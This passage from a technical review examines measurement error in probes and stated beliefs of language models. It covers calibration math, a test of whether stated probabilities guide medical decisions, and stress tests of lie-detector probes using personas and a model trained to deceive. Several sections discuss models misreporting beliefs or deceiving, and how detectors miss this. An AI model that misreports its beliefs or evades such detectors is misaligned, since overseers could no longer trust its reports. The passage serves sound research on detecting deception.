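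In a calibration study of diet, for example, researchers might compare what people say they ate with the sodium measured in their urine, because they have independent reasons to think the urine measure is right on average. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* advises anyone who uses an imperfect reference to also test how the results change under different assumptions about that reference. Every reference for a belief proxy is imperfect, but a second proxy may still help as an instrumental variable, though only under assumptions about its own errors.

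Researchers could calibrate a probe on statements about drawing coloured balls from many urns, then use the result to correct its readings on other statements, such as those about the Sun. The correction would be valid only if the probe made the same errors on both kinds of statement.

### When the errors are not classical

Repeated readings are the one source of information that belief researchers can usually get, but they reveal only errors that change between readings. Keogh and White describe a more general model:

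*X = ψ + θB + E*

Here *ψ* is a constant shift, and *θ* is the factor by which the proxy stretches or compresses differences in belief. The errors in repeated readings may also have a correlation *ρ* above zero, because part of each error is stable. Repeated readings cannot reveal any of these three quantities. A constant shift doesn't affect slopes, although it does affect averages and cut-offs. The other two change the correction. If *λ\** is the coefficient from regressing one reading on another, the right divisor is

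*λ = (λ\* − ρ) / [θ(1 − ρ)]*

Suppose *λ\** is 0.90, which seems excellent, and the observed slope is 0.45.

| Assumption | Divisor *λ* | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| Classical error (*θ* = 1, *ρ* = 0) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Half the error variance is stable (*ρ* = 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Most of the error variance is stable (*ρ* = 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The proxy exaggerates differences (*θ* = 1.5) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
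| The proxy compresses differences (*θ* = 0.5) | 1.80 | 0.25 |

The same data are compatible with all five slopes. Keogh and White recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers repeat the correction over a range of plausible values and report how the answer changes. Researchers have to choose that range from their knowledge of the subject. Nutrition researchers can draw on the few nutrients for which a biological measure exists, but researchers studying language models' beliefs have much less evidence to use.

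Stable error is probably the most serious of these problems for probes. In the earlier example, the proxy had a reliability of 0.91, but belief made up only 0.30 of its variance. If the stable error is unrelated to the outcome, the observed slope is 0.30 of the true slope, and dividing by the reliability raises it to only 0.33 of the true slope.

Stable error may also be related to the outcome. Sherlock and colleagues explain that such differential error is more likely when researchers measure a separate stand-in rather than a noisy version of the thing itself. They cite a heart disease study that used total cholesterol in place of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol. Total cholesterol was still related to disease after the researchers accounted for LDL. A probe that responds to a sentence's familiarity could behave the same way. A model might repeat "The Sun orbits the Earth" partly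 because the sentence is common in books, so the probe would predict the repetition even if belief had nothing to do with it. Regression calibration would then enlarge a relationship that belief did not cause.

Researchers can test the classical condition that the size of the error does not change with the level of belief by plotting the difference between two readings of each statement against their average. The size probably does change when beliefs are expressed as probabilities, because a belief of 0.02 leaves little room for error below it. Converting probabilities to log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], removes the limits at 0 and 1 and may make the errors more even. However, a belief of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds, and researchers who use log-odds must assume that their relationship with the outcome is linear.

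### A probe in a new setting

Moving a probe to new data can change its errors. Tsvilodub and colleagues found an example in their flight task, where an ideal Bayesian observer can calculate the probability of each preference from the user's earlier choices. They trained linear probes to predict these probabilities from the activations of a Gemma 2 9B model fine-tuned to imitate that observer. In the training data, the users always chose the flight that best matched their preferences.

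The researchers then tested the probes on conversations where one or three of the user's choices were random. Random choices are poor evidence, so the ideal observer becomes less certain. The decoded beliefs still put too much probability on a few possibilities. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal observer's beliefs, which would be 0 if the two were identical, was 0.52 with one random choice and 0.58 with three.

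Raising each decoded probability to the power of about 0.2 and rescaling the results to add up to 1 removed most of the mismatch. With two possibilities, this would turn 0.90 and 0.10 into about 0.61 and 0.39. The divergence fell to 0.083 and 0.059. Some of this improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the adjustment flattens any set of probabilities and the ideal probabilities are already flatter on noisy data.

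Tsvilodub and colleagues speculate that the probes were too sharp because they were trained only on noise-free conversations. If so, the error is systematic, and running the probes again would not reveal it. A correction based on repeated readings would treat the sharp probabilities as reliable.

Some of the sharpness may also come from the model itself. The researchers compared the probes with the beliefs of an ideal observer, not with the model's own, and the model was overconfident in its choices too. It gave an average probability of 0.74 to the flight it recommended, while the ideal observer gave 0.46 to its own recommendation. If the model was too certain about the user's preferences, flattening the probe's output would have made the probe a worse measure of the model's beliefs.

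## When a noisy report looks like hidden knowledge

A probe's score or a model's action sometimes predicts an outcome better than the model's stated belief does. The model may have hidden knowledge that its stated belief leaves out, but random error in the stated belief produces the same pattern even when there is no hidden knowledge.

### What a noisy control leaves behind

Suppose a model's report and a probe measure the same belief with independent random errors. The belief has a variance of 1, and the errors have variances of *s₁* for the report and *s₂* for the probe. To keep the case simple, let the outcome equal the belief. If a researcher regresses the outcome on both proxies, the coefficients *b₁* (report) and *b₂* (probe) satisfy

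*(1 + s₁)b₁ + b₂ = 1*

*b₁ + (1 + s₂)b₂ = 1*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *s₁b₁ = s₂b₂*, and substituting this into the second gives

*b₂ = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂)*

The probe therefore keeps a positive coefficient whenever the report contains random error, even though they measure the same thing. When the error makes the report too low, the probe will usually be higher than the report, and so will the belief.

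| Error variance of the report | Error variance of the probe | Probe's coefficient | Variance explained by the report alone | Variance explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 91% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 67% | 92% |

Even in the second row, where the report's reliability is 0.91, 50 statements would usually be enough to make the probe's contribution statistically significant. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the coefficient stays the same while its margin of error shrinks. In 2016, Jacob Westfall and Tal Yarkoni described the general problem in psychology in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. They found that false positive rates were highest, approaching 100% in some cases, when samples were large and the measures were moderately reliable.

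Researchers can get a first indication of this problem by testing whether the report also predicts the outcome beyond the probe. It will if both proxies are noisy, because its coefficient is *s₂*/(*s₁* + *s₂* + *s₁s₂*). By the original reasoning, this would imply that the report contains knowledge the model lacks. A researcher who knows *s₁* can correct for the report's noise by subtracting *s₁* from the report's variance. The first equation then becomes *b₁ + b₂ = 1*, and the probe's coefficient falls to zero, as it should.

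### A test that compares reports with decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that uses a model's decisions instead of a probe in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition, and ask for a diagnosis in a separate conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second. If the stated probability is the belief the model used to make the diagnosis, the two should be consistent in certain ways.

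Their decision model has a true state *θ*, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. The agent sees some evidence, forms a belief *p* that *θ* = 1, and attaches a utility *u*(*a*, *θ*) to each action *a* in each state. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest expected utility. Yamin and colleagues allow for less consistent agents, which choose a set of action probabilities *q* to maximise

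*Σ qₐ[p u(a, 1) + (1 − p) u(a, 0)] − C(q)*

The sum runs over the actions, and *C* is a strictly convex penalty that can make the agent spread its choices across several actions. With one standard penalty, the agent usually takes the better action but sometimes a worse one, and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Other penalties describe agents with preferences the researcher cannot see, or agents that stay close to a default policy, as many language models learn to do in training.

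The researchers don't need to know the utilities, so they don't have to rely on payments for accuracy, which may not motivate a model. They do assume that utility depends only on the action and the patient's true state, not on the evidence. Without this restriction, they could explain any pattern of diagnoses by supposing that the model prefers whichever action it takes for each patient, regardless of its beliefs.

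The first condition, sufficiency, is that among patients for whom the model reports the same probability, its action should carry no further information about who is ill. This follows because the evidence can affect the action only through the belief. If sufficiency fails, the reported probability cannot be the belief of such an agent, whatever utilities and penalty we assume. The condition also holds for agents that weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities in the ways prospect theory describes.

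Monotonicity requires the actions to shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. Let *dₐ* = *u*(*a*, 1) − *u*(*a*, 0), which is how much more action *a* is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. The average of *dₐ*, weighted by how often the model takes each action, must not fall as the reported probability rises. Suppose *d* is 1 for diagnosing the illness, 0.4 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out. If a model takes these actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time when it reports 0.3, the average is 0.22. If it takes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time when it reports 0.7, the average is 0.62, so monotonicity holds here.

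Since nobody knows a model's values of *d*, Yamin and colleagues search for the values that fit best. They sort the reports into five groups from low to high and use linear programming to maximize the smallest rise between neighbouring groups. This maximum is the margin, which lies between −1 and 1. A negative margin means no values of *d* work, as would happen if a model diagnosed the condition at reports of 0.1 and 0.9 but not at 0.5.

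Neither condition is enough alone. A model could round every belief to 0.2 or 0.8 before reporting it, but act on the exact belief. It would pass monotonicity because it would act more often when its reports were higher, but it would fail sufficiency because its actions would carry information that the rounding removed. The paper also describes an agent that reports random numbers and acts at random. Its actions carry no information about the patients, so it satisfies sufficiency without having any belief. Only strict monotonicity excludes this agent, because it acts at the same rate at every report, and the non-strict form only requires that the rate never fall as reports rise. A margin of zero is therefore weak evidence that a report guides action.

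Such a test can establish these two conditions and nothing more. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both hold, some near-rational agent with the reported belief would behave just as the model does, provided the penalty is allowed to be convex without being strictly convex. If either condition fails, no such agent exists. They describe passing the test as closer to a failure to refute the report than to proof that the model holds the belief, and say a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

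A model can misreport its beliefs in a simple way and still pass. Suppose it always reports the square of its belief, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. It passes both conditions because each report still corresponds to one belief and a higher report still means a higher belief. A model that reported one minus its belief would also pass, because the test allows the utilities to be reversed. The test is therefore sensitive to random error but not to consistent distortion, which is what someone looking for deception would most want to find.

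### Results in four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks. Two tasks used real records. In one, the models used electrocardiogram findings and other details to judge whether patients had structural heart disease. In the other, they used data from a US health survey to judge whether people had diabetes or prediabetes. The other two tasks, on fever and on crying in infants, used probability models built by an expert in paediatric medicine. Each dataset had 200 cases, and the researchers repeated every query five times.

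To get a decision, the researchers asked the model whether it felt able to decide and what it would decide if it had to. They converted the answers into three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

The study rejected sufficiency in all 16 combinations of task and setting, using conditional mutual information, which is zero when the action adds nothing to the report. Estimates ranged from 0.02 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes to 0.42 for Llama on crying, and every 95% confidence interval was above zero.

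To see how much the missing information mattered, they trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a patient was ill. One forest used only the reported probability, and the other also used the action. The table gives the average reduction in squared error from adding the action, the average monotonicity margin, and the typical spread of repeated reports about the same case.

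| Setting | Reduction in error (95% interval) | Monotonicity margin | Standard deviation of repeated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.052 | 0.110 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.112 | 0.091 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.074 | 0.097 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that reports are imperfect summaries of what models use in their decisions, but that the gaps are small for the strongest models they tested. The averages hide large differences between tasks and settings. Adding the action reduced the error by 16.3% for heart disease but 2.1% for fever. On diabetes, it reduced the error by about 30% for Llama but by almost nothing in the other three settings.

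The two measures of sufficiency also disagree. The random forests showed a clear improvement in only 8 of the 16 combinations, and for DeepSeek on crying, adding the action made the predictions worse. The highest mutual information, 0.42, is especially hard to believe. For a yes-or-no outcome, it implies that knowing the action should reduce the squared error by at least 40%, but the reduction with the random forests was 11%. The repeated queries may explain the gap, because five answers about one patient share a single outcome and are not independent evidence. The researchers kept each patient's answers together when they tested the random forests but don't mention doing so for the mutual information, so some of the 16 rejections may be less reliable than they look.

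Results were better for monotonicity. The margin was clearly positive in nine combinations and compatible with zero in six, including all four for diabetes. Only Llama on fever clearly violated the condition, with a margin of −0.011. Llama had the largest margin, 0.266, on crying, where its actions still contained information that its reports lacked. A model's reports can therefore strongly guide its actions and still leave out some of the information it uses.

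### Honest slips fail the same test

A model can fail sufficiency without withholding anything. For example, suppose a model's belief about an event is 0.2 in half of cases and 0.8 in the other half, and these beliefs are calibrated, so the event happens 20% of the time when the belief is 0.2 and 80% of the time when it is 0.8. The model always acts on its belief and tries to report it honestly, but random slips swap the two numbers in 10% of its reports.

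Among cases with a report of 0.8, the belief is 0.8 in 90% and 0.2 in the rest, so the event happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them. Once the researcher also knows the action, the rate is 80% or 20%, depending on the action. Sufficiency fails because the action contains information that the report lacks, even though the model hides nothing. Monotonicity holds because the model acts as if the event is likely in 90% of cases with the higher report and 10% of cases with the lower one.

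Including the action reduces the squared error from 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192 with the report alone to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160. This 17% reduction is slightly more than Llama's average. If the model swapped only 2.4% of its reports, the reduction would be 5%, similar to the averages for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

Yamin and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, that the reports were merely miscalibrated. They adjusted the reports to match the observed rates of illness and repeated the test, but the actions still added information, often more than before. This rules out miscalibration as the only cause, but it doesn't address random slips. In the example, calibration would change every report of 0.8 to 0.74 without revealing which of them were slips.

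Averaging repeated reports reduces random errors. If the researcher in the example asked five times and took the majority answer, it would be wrong in only 0.9% of cases, and the benefit of knowing the action would fall from 17% to about 2%. But if the model always gave the wrong number for the same 10% of cases, all five reports would agree and the benefit would stay at 17%.

The five repeats in the medical study could have supported this comparison. Yamin and colleagues used them to measure how much reports vary and to check that predictions worked on new patients, but they don't describe averaging the reports or correcting for noise. Their published figures still allow a rough check of the heart disease results. If the average of a model's repeated reports matched the actual rate of disease, removing the noise could reduce the squared error by at most the variance of the reports around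 that average. The researchers chose heart patients whose true risks were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1, so even a perfect forecaster would have a squared error of about 1/6. Dividing the variance by 1/6 therefore gives the largest percentage reduction that removing the noise could produce.

| Setting | Standard deviation of repeated reports | Largest reduction from random slips | Observed reduction (95% interval) |
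|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.079 | 3.7% | 18.4% (1.0 to 31.7) |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.059 | 2.1% | 9.9% (2.9 to 17.8) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.078 | 3.7% | 22.4% (9.6 to 33.0) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.159 | 15.2% | 14.6% (6.2 to 22.6) |

Random slips could account for all of Llama's gap. They probably don't account for DeepSeek's gap or that of GPT-5 with high reasoning. The interval for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is too wide to tell. These limits depend on calibration. If the reports were too cautious, with the real risk rising two points for each point of reported risk, the limits would be four times as large, and random slips could account for the gaps in all four settings, allowing for the margins of error.

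A gap that remained after averaging would still not prove that a model was withholding information, because averaging does not remove stable errors. For example, a model might neglect a symptom when asked for a probability but take it into account when making a diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues found a sign of such errors in Llama. When they told it that they would score its probabilities by squared error, its reports changed by a root mean square of 0.218, more than twice the spread of its repeated reports. For the other settings, the change was about as large as the spread of repeated reports.

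Rewording the request would help reveal stable errors of this kind. To show that a model is withholding its belief, researchers would also need to vary its reasons for concealing that belief and find that the gap grows when the model has more to gain from concealment. The medical prompts gave the models no obvious reason to conceal a diagnosis.

### Probes that do better than answers

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers for similar reasons. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) studied this difference in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early language models. When asked "Is Sting a police officer?", one model gave "yes" a probability of 0.7, but a linear probe on its activations favoured "no". Some researchers had compared such cases to lying.

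The researchers sorted each prediction by how much probability the probe and the model's answer gave to the correct option, with divisions at one third and two thirds. This separates three kinds of disagreement:

| Name | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confabulation | The model is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain |
| Heterogeneity | The probe and the answers do better on different questions |
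| "Deception" | The probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong |

Liu and colleagues use the term "deception" only because earlier papers did, and do not claim that the models intended to mislead anyone. They tested the models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims). Most disagreements between the probe and the model's answer were of the other two kinds. "Deception" was common only in CREAK, where the probe was also wrong in many cases. In BoolQ and SciQ, the answer was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse.

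Independent errors would produce this near-balance. If the probe and the answer were each confidently wrong on a random 10% of questions, the probe would be right and the answer wrong on 9%, and the opposite would happen on another 9%. A researcher who looked only at the first group would find many apparent lies. An imbalance would be more interesting, but it could just mean that the probe was more accurate. If the probe were right on 90% of questions and the answer on 80%, independent errors would make the two figures 18% and 8%.

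The probes also had an unfair advantage, because Liu and colleagues trained them on labelled examples from each dataset, while the models answered without any training on the task. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same examples, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and CREAK, by 6.9% and 4.0%, although the probe remained 1.7% better on BoolQ. On CREAK, the original models had answered correctly only 50% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The prompt may explain this better than hidden knowledge does, and Liu and colleagues expect that better prompts exist.

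Liu and colleagues also combined the two methods by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. For GPT-J on SciQ, the answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%. They interpret this as evidence that the answers and the probe rely on partly different information. But averaging two noisy readings of the same information would also improve accuracy, as in the regression at the start.

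Repeating the comparison could distinguish these explanations. If the two methods rely on different information, the probe should do better on the same questions each time researchers reword them or retrain the probe on a new sample. If the differences are random, those questions should change. Liu and colleagues report that other question formats made no striking difference to their results, but the totals could be similar even if the probe did better on different questions each time.

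Later studies of hidden knowledge need the same checks if they compare a trained probe's ranking of possible answers with the ranking from the model's own probabilities. Before attributing the probe's higher score to hidden knowledge, researchers would need to average the model's answers over several wordings, give the answers as much training as the probe, and report how often the answers were right where the probe was wrong.

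### How firmly a model holds its own answer

Noise can also make a model seem to give up its beliefs too easily. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a model that has begun to favour an answer receives another from outside. For example, they ask for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and say that a calculator showed 137. They describe the effect with the formula

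*log-odds after = w × log-odds before + effect of the evidence*

The log-odds compare the suggested answer with the correct one, and *w* is the weight the model gives to its initial view. For a receiver that follows Bayes' rule, *w* is 1, because evidence adds to the initial log-odds without shrinking them. Suppose two wrong suggestions have initial log-odds of −2 and −6, and the evidence for each is equally strong. A Bayesian receiver would keep the difference of 4 between them, but a model with *w* = 0.5 would reduce it to 2.

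Kawada and Kellis calculated log-odds from the probabilities that the models gave each answer, first without the suggestion and then with it. The weight a model gives its prior view is the slope from regressing the log-odds with the suggestion on the log-odds without it, across wrong suggestions for the same problem. This weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they tested on arithmetic, and they conclude that every model discounts its prior view.

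The researchers also tested whether models use checks they can perform. In one task, a model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. When given a suggested solution that broke the constraints, twelve models adopted it in 93% to 100% of trials. When asked about the same suggestions separately, most of the models rejected nearly all of them. Qwen3-32B rejected them all, though it adopted every one during the task.

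Random errors cannot produce a contrast this consistent. But the models could write out their working when they judged a suggestion, and were prompted to give only the answer when they solved the problem, so the knowledge may not have been available when they answered. The judging test with working also contained no valid solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. A separate test on individual constraints included valid and invalid cases, and eleven of the twelve models could tell them apart to some degree.

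A model could reject some wrong answers to an arithmetic problem by checking only the last digit. If the correct answer is 127, it could reject the suggestion 138 this way, but not 137. A model that uses this check should therefore adopt suggestions like 137 more often than ones like 138. But models also find suggestions with the correct last digit more plausible before they see any evidence, so Kawada and Kellis control for this prior plausibility.

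Their appendix on errors in variables concerns what happens if the measure of support is noisy. Let *α* be the real effect of support on adoption, *β* the real effect of the last-digit check, and *g* the difference in real support between suggestions that pass the check and those that fail it. Let *λ* be the reliability of the support measure among suggestions with the same result on the check. In a linear regression, the estimated effects are

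*estimated α = λα*

*estimated β = β + α(1 − λ)g*

The second line is the general form of the noisy-control problem, and it reduces to the earlier formula for *b₂* when there are two proxies for one belief. Suggestions that passed the check had 3.65 to 6.47 log-probability units more support, so *g* is positive and the bias makes the check look more influential than it is. For example, if *α* is 0.25, *λ* is 0.8 and *g* is 5, noise alone adds 0.25 to the estimate.

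The appendix therefore shows that if a model's estimated use of the check is zero or negative, noise cannot be hiding a real positive effect. Kawada and Kellis extend this result from linear to logistic regression, assuming that the errors are classical and normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the estimates of about 0.04 for two of the Llama models indicate little use of the check. The positive estimates of 0.32 and 0.37 for two Gemma models are less secure, because bias of the size in the example would account for most of either.

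Steering provides evidence that does not depend on the noisy control. Shifting the smaller Gemma model's activations along a direction associated with the check raised its acceptance of suggestions from 37% to 53%, while shifting them along a random direction had little effect. Neither shift made much difference to the smallest Llama model. The difference between the two models is therefore probably not just measurement error.

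The appendix doesn't rule out noise as an explanation for the low weights on prior views, and its first equation implies that noise could produce them. If the measure of a rational receiver's prior view had a reliability of 0.5, ordinary attenuation would make the receiver's weight on that view appear to be 0.5.

It is hard to tell from the paper how much this matters. Kawada and Kellis compared their support measure with two estimates based on how often the model gave each answer in repeated samples, then fitted a latent-variable model, which estimates what the measures have in common. The support measure's loading, or how strongly it follows the common factor, was between 0.38 and 0.58. For the larger Gemma model, the loading was 0.58 and the weight on its prior view was 0.51. If 0.58 were the reliability, the corrected weight would be 0.88. But if it is a standardised loading, the reliability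 is its square, 0.34, and the corrected weight would be 1.5, which would mean the model gives its prior view too much weight.

Neither correction is trustworthy, because the error is probably not random. The support measure is an exact probability that the model computes for a given prompt, so recomputing it would give the same number. The two sampling estimates resemble each other partly because they share a procedure, which can lower the loading of a measure obtained differently. If the prior view means the model's probabilities under that prompt, there is no measurement error and the low weights are accurate. If it means a belief that should persist across prompts, researchers would need to measure it under several wordings before comparing the weight with 1.

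A comparison within each model is safer. In all nine models, the weight was lower when the suggestion came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). The measure of prior support was the same in both cases, so its random error would shrink both weights by the same proportion and could not create the difference.

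## Whether a truth probe measures something else

A probe can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong attribute. A belief probe has discriminant validity if its score does not change when another attribute changes but the model's belief stays the same. The other attribute may still be correlated with belief. For example, models are trained on true sentences more often than false ones, so a good belief probe will tend to score familiar sentences higher. But among sentences that the model believes equally, familiarity should not affect the score.

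Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses a small example to show that accuracy cannot test this. Let *T* be 1 for sentences with the target attribute and 0 for the rest, and let *N* do the same for a rival attribute. Compare two scores:

*s₁ = T*

*s₂ = T + 0.5N*

Sentences with the target attribute get 1 or 1.5 on the second score, and the others get 0 or 0.5. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when *N* changes.

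Klein then measured the effect in real probes. In one setting, the probes were meant to score opinions of the service in restaurant reviews but might instead track opinions of the food, which matched in 90% of the training reviews. Klein rewrote only the comments on the food and tested the Qwen2.5-7B probes whose AUROCs were statistically equivalent to the best one. Their service scores moved by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. When opinions of food and service were unrelated in the training reviews, the scores of the most accurate probes moved by only 2% to 28% of the gap.

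A reader can check whether an edited review still praises the service, but researchers have to assume that editing a prompt doesn't change the model's belief. That assumption is reasonable when they change the brackets around an answer, but much less reasonable when they tell the model to play someone else.

### Five rivals of belief

| Rival attribute | Why a truth probe might track it | A case that separates it from truth |
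|---|---|---|
| Likelihood as text | Models usually give true answers more probability | A quiz where the earlier answers were mostly wrong |
| Compliance with instructions | Developers train models to be honest, so a lie usually breaks a rule | A true answer in a forbidden format |
| A played character's belief | The usual assistant character accepts most facts | An ancient astronomer who denies that the Earth moves |
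| Plausibility | False training sentences often sound absurd | "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" |
| Coherence with context | True sentences usually fit what came before | A conversation that has already asserted a falsehood |

Likelihood can mean several things, including the probability of an answer after a particular prompt and the perplexity of a whole statement, which is higher when the statement is less probable under the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how far reworded statements differ from the text in a model's pre-training data, and argues that truth probes depend on resemblance to that text.

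### Fifteen personas that deny the facts

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues tested linear probes from earlier work against three of these alternatives. They started with 15 personas whose views contradict established facts. Five are from the real world, such as a flat-earther, five are from fiction, such as a wizard from Harry Potter, and five are historical, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer who is asked whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year.

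Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona, which produced 8,916 responses. A judge model removed questions where either answer was unclear, and one of the researchers checked the rest by hand.

The researchers count a response as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, even if it fits the persona. To establish the default belief, they sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant, which had no incentive to lie, and dropped the question if the assistant disagreed with the facts. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood misinforms the user regardless of why the model produced it.

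Dropping those questions leaves no cases where the assistant's belief and the truth differ, which is the usual problem with testing on known facts. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at cases where the two do differ. When a model confidently misjudged answers, probes trained on correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu treats this as a problem because the probes were supposed to track correctness. For a belief probe, the same result would be a good sign if the model's judgement of its own answers reflects its belief.

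In the 8,916 responses, every true answer follows the assistant's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), and every false answer follows a persona's. A detector that used only the system prompt would therefore get an AUROC of 1. A detector could also use likelihood, since the true answer was the more likely one in 83% of Llama's pairs.

Von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same persona prompt to remove the first cue. A "staunch conspiracy theorist" says in one example that the moon landing was real and in another that the government filmed it in Hollywood. In this same-prompt design, the true answer is also the less likely one and departs from the instructed role.

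Inserting text the model would not have written in that setting does not, by itself, explain the probes' poor results here. The researchers checked this by placing both answers after the assistant's prompt instead of the persona prompt. Seven of the nine older probes did better there, and one rose from 0.328 to 0.991.

### Setting truth against one rival at a time

Von Klinski and colleagues also built three datasets in which truth runs against a particular rival.

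In the likelihood test, the model plays a quiz that gives points for wrong answers, and most of the earlier answers are wrong. By the final question, the false answer was more likely than the true one in every pair. In the persona belief test, the model plays characters such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. In the compliance test, the model must add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so the shape of the brackets does not reveal the label.

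The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data of the probe | Original responses | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
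| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" Yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
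| "Are you being deceptive?" Yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Six of the nine older probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the original responses. Three fell below chance in the same-prompt design, and eight fell below chance on compliance, seven of them to 0.17 or less. The ninth probe, built from "Are you being deceptive?", points the wrong way on the original responses. Reversing it to correct this would make its compliance score 0.044, similar to the others.

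Some of these tests involve more than one rival explanation. The quiz prompt prints the correct answer before the model replies, so a probe could score 1.000 on likelihood by checking whether the reply matches that word. In the compliance test, an answer in the wrong brackets is probably also unlikely as text. But likelihood can't easily explain the result for the "Did you lie?" probe, because that probe scored 1.000 when likelihood and truth were opposed in the quiz.

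The choice of layer may also partly explain the poor results for plain statements. Von Klinski and colleagues read their probe at layer 18. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a similar probe on the same model, and it worked in chat at layer 56 but performed at chance at layers 24 to 30.

### What an AUROC near zero means

With 200 true and 200 false answers, as in the compliance test, a probe that produced only noise would rarely score outside 0.44 to 0.56. A score of 0.07 means that the probe consistently ranked the answers by something negatively correlated with truth.

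Suppose a probe's score is

*s = tT + rR + E*

where *T* is 1 for true answers, *R* is 1 for answers that follow the instruction, and *E* is normally distributed random error with standard deviation *σ*. In the compliance dataset, every true answer breaks the instruction and every false one follows it, so true answers average *t* and false ones average *r*. The AUROC is then

*AUROC = Φ[(t − r) / (σ√2)]*

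where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe gives compliance more weight than truth, *t − r* is negative and the AUROC is below 0.5.

Reducing the noise makes such a score worse. An AUROC of 0.07 corresponds to −1.48 inside the brackets. Halving the variance of the error would change this to −2.09 and lower the AUROC to 0.02, and removing the error altogether would lower it to 0. Correcting for random error doesn't fix the score either, because dividing a relationship by a reliability makes it larger without changing its sign. Reversing the probe also doesn't help, because the chat-format probe's score would rise from 0.105 to 0.895 on compliance but fall from 0.899 to 0.101 on the original responses.

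In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu uses a game to demonstrate the problem. The model knows a secret number, 0 or 1, and should tell it to an ally but give an opponent the other number. With allies, the true number and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. With opponents they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the true number and for the called-for answer must add up to 1.

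One Gemma-2-9B model was rewarded in training for deceiving opponents, and it deceived them every time. On that model, this probe scored 0.006 when judged against the truth, and therefore 0.994 when judged against the answer the game called for. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there, and the first probe's low score alone doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a copy of the number from the prompt.

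Testing the first kind of probe on more conversations with allies would not have revealed the problem. In another model, Jayabahu found two probes that classified held-out conversations with allies perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with opponents.

### How far the new probe gets

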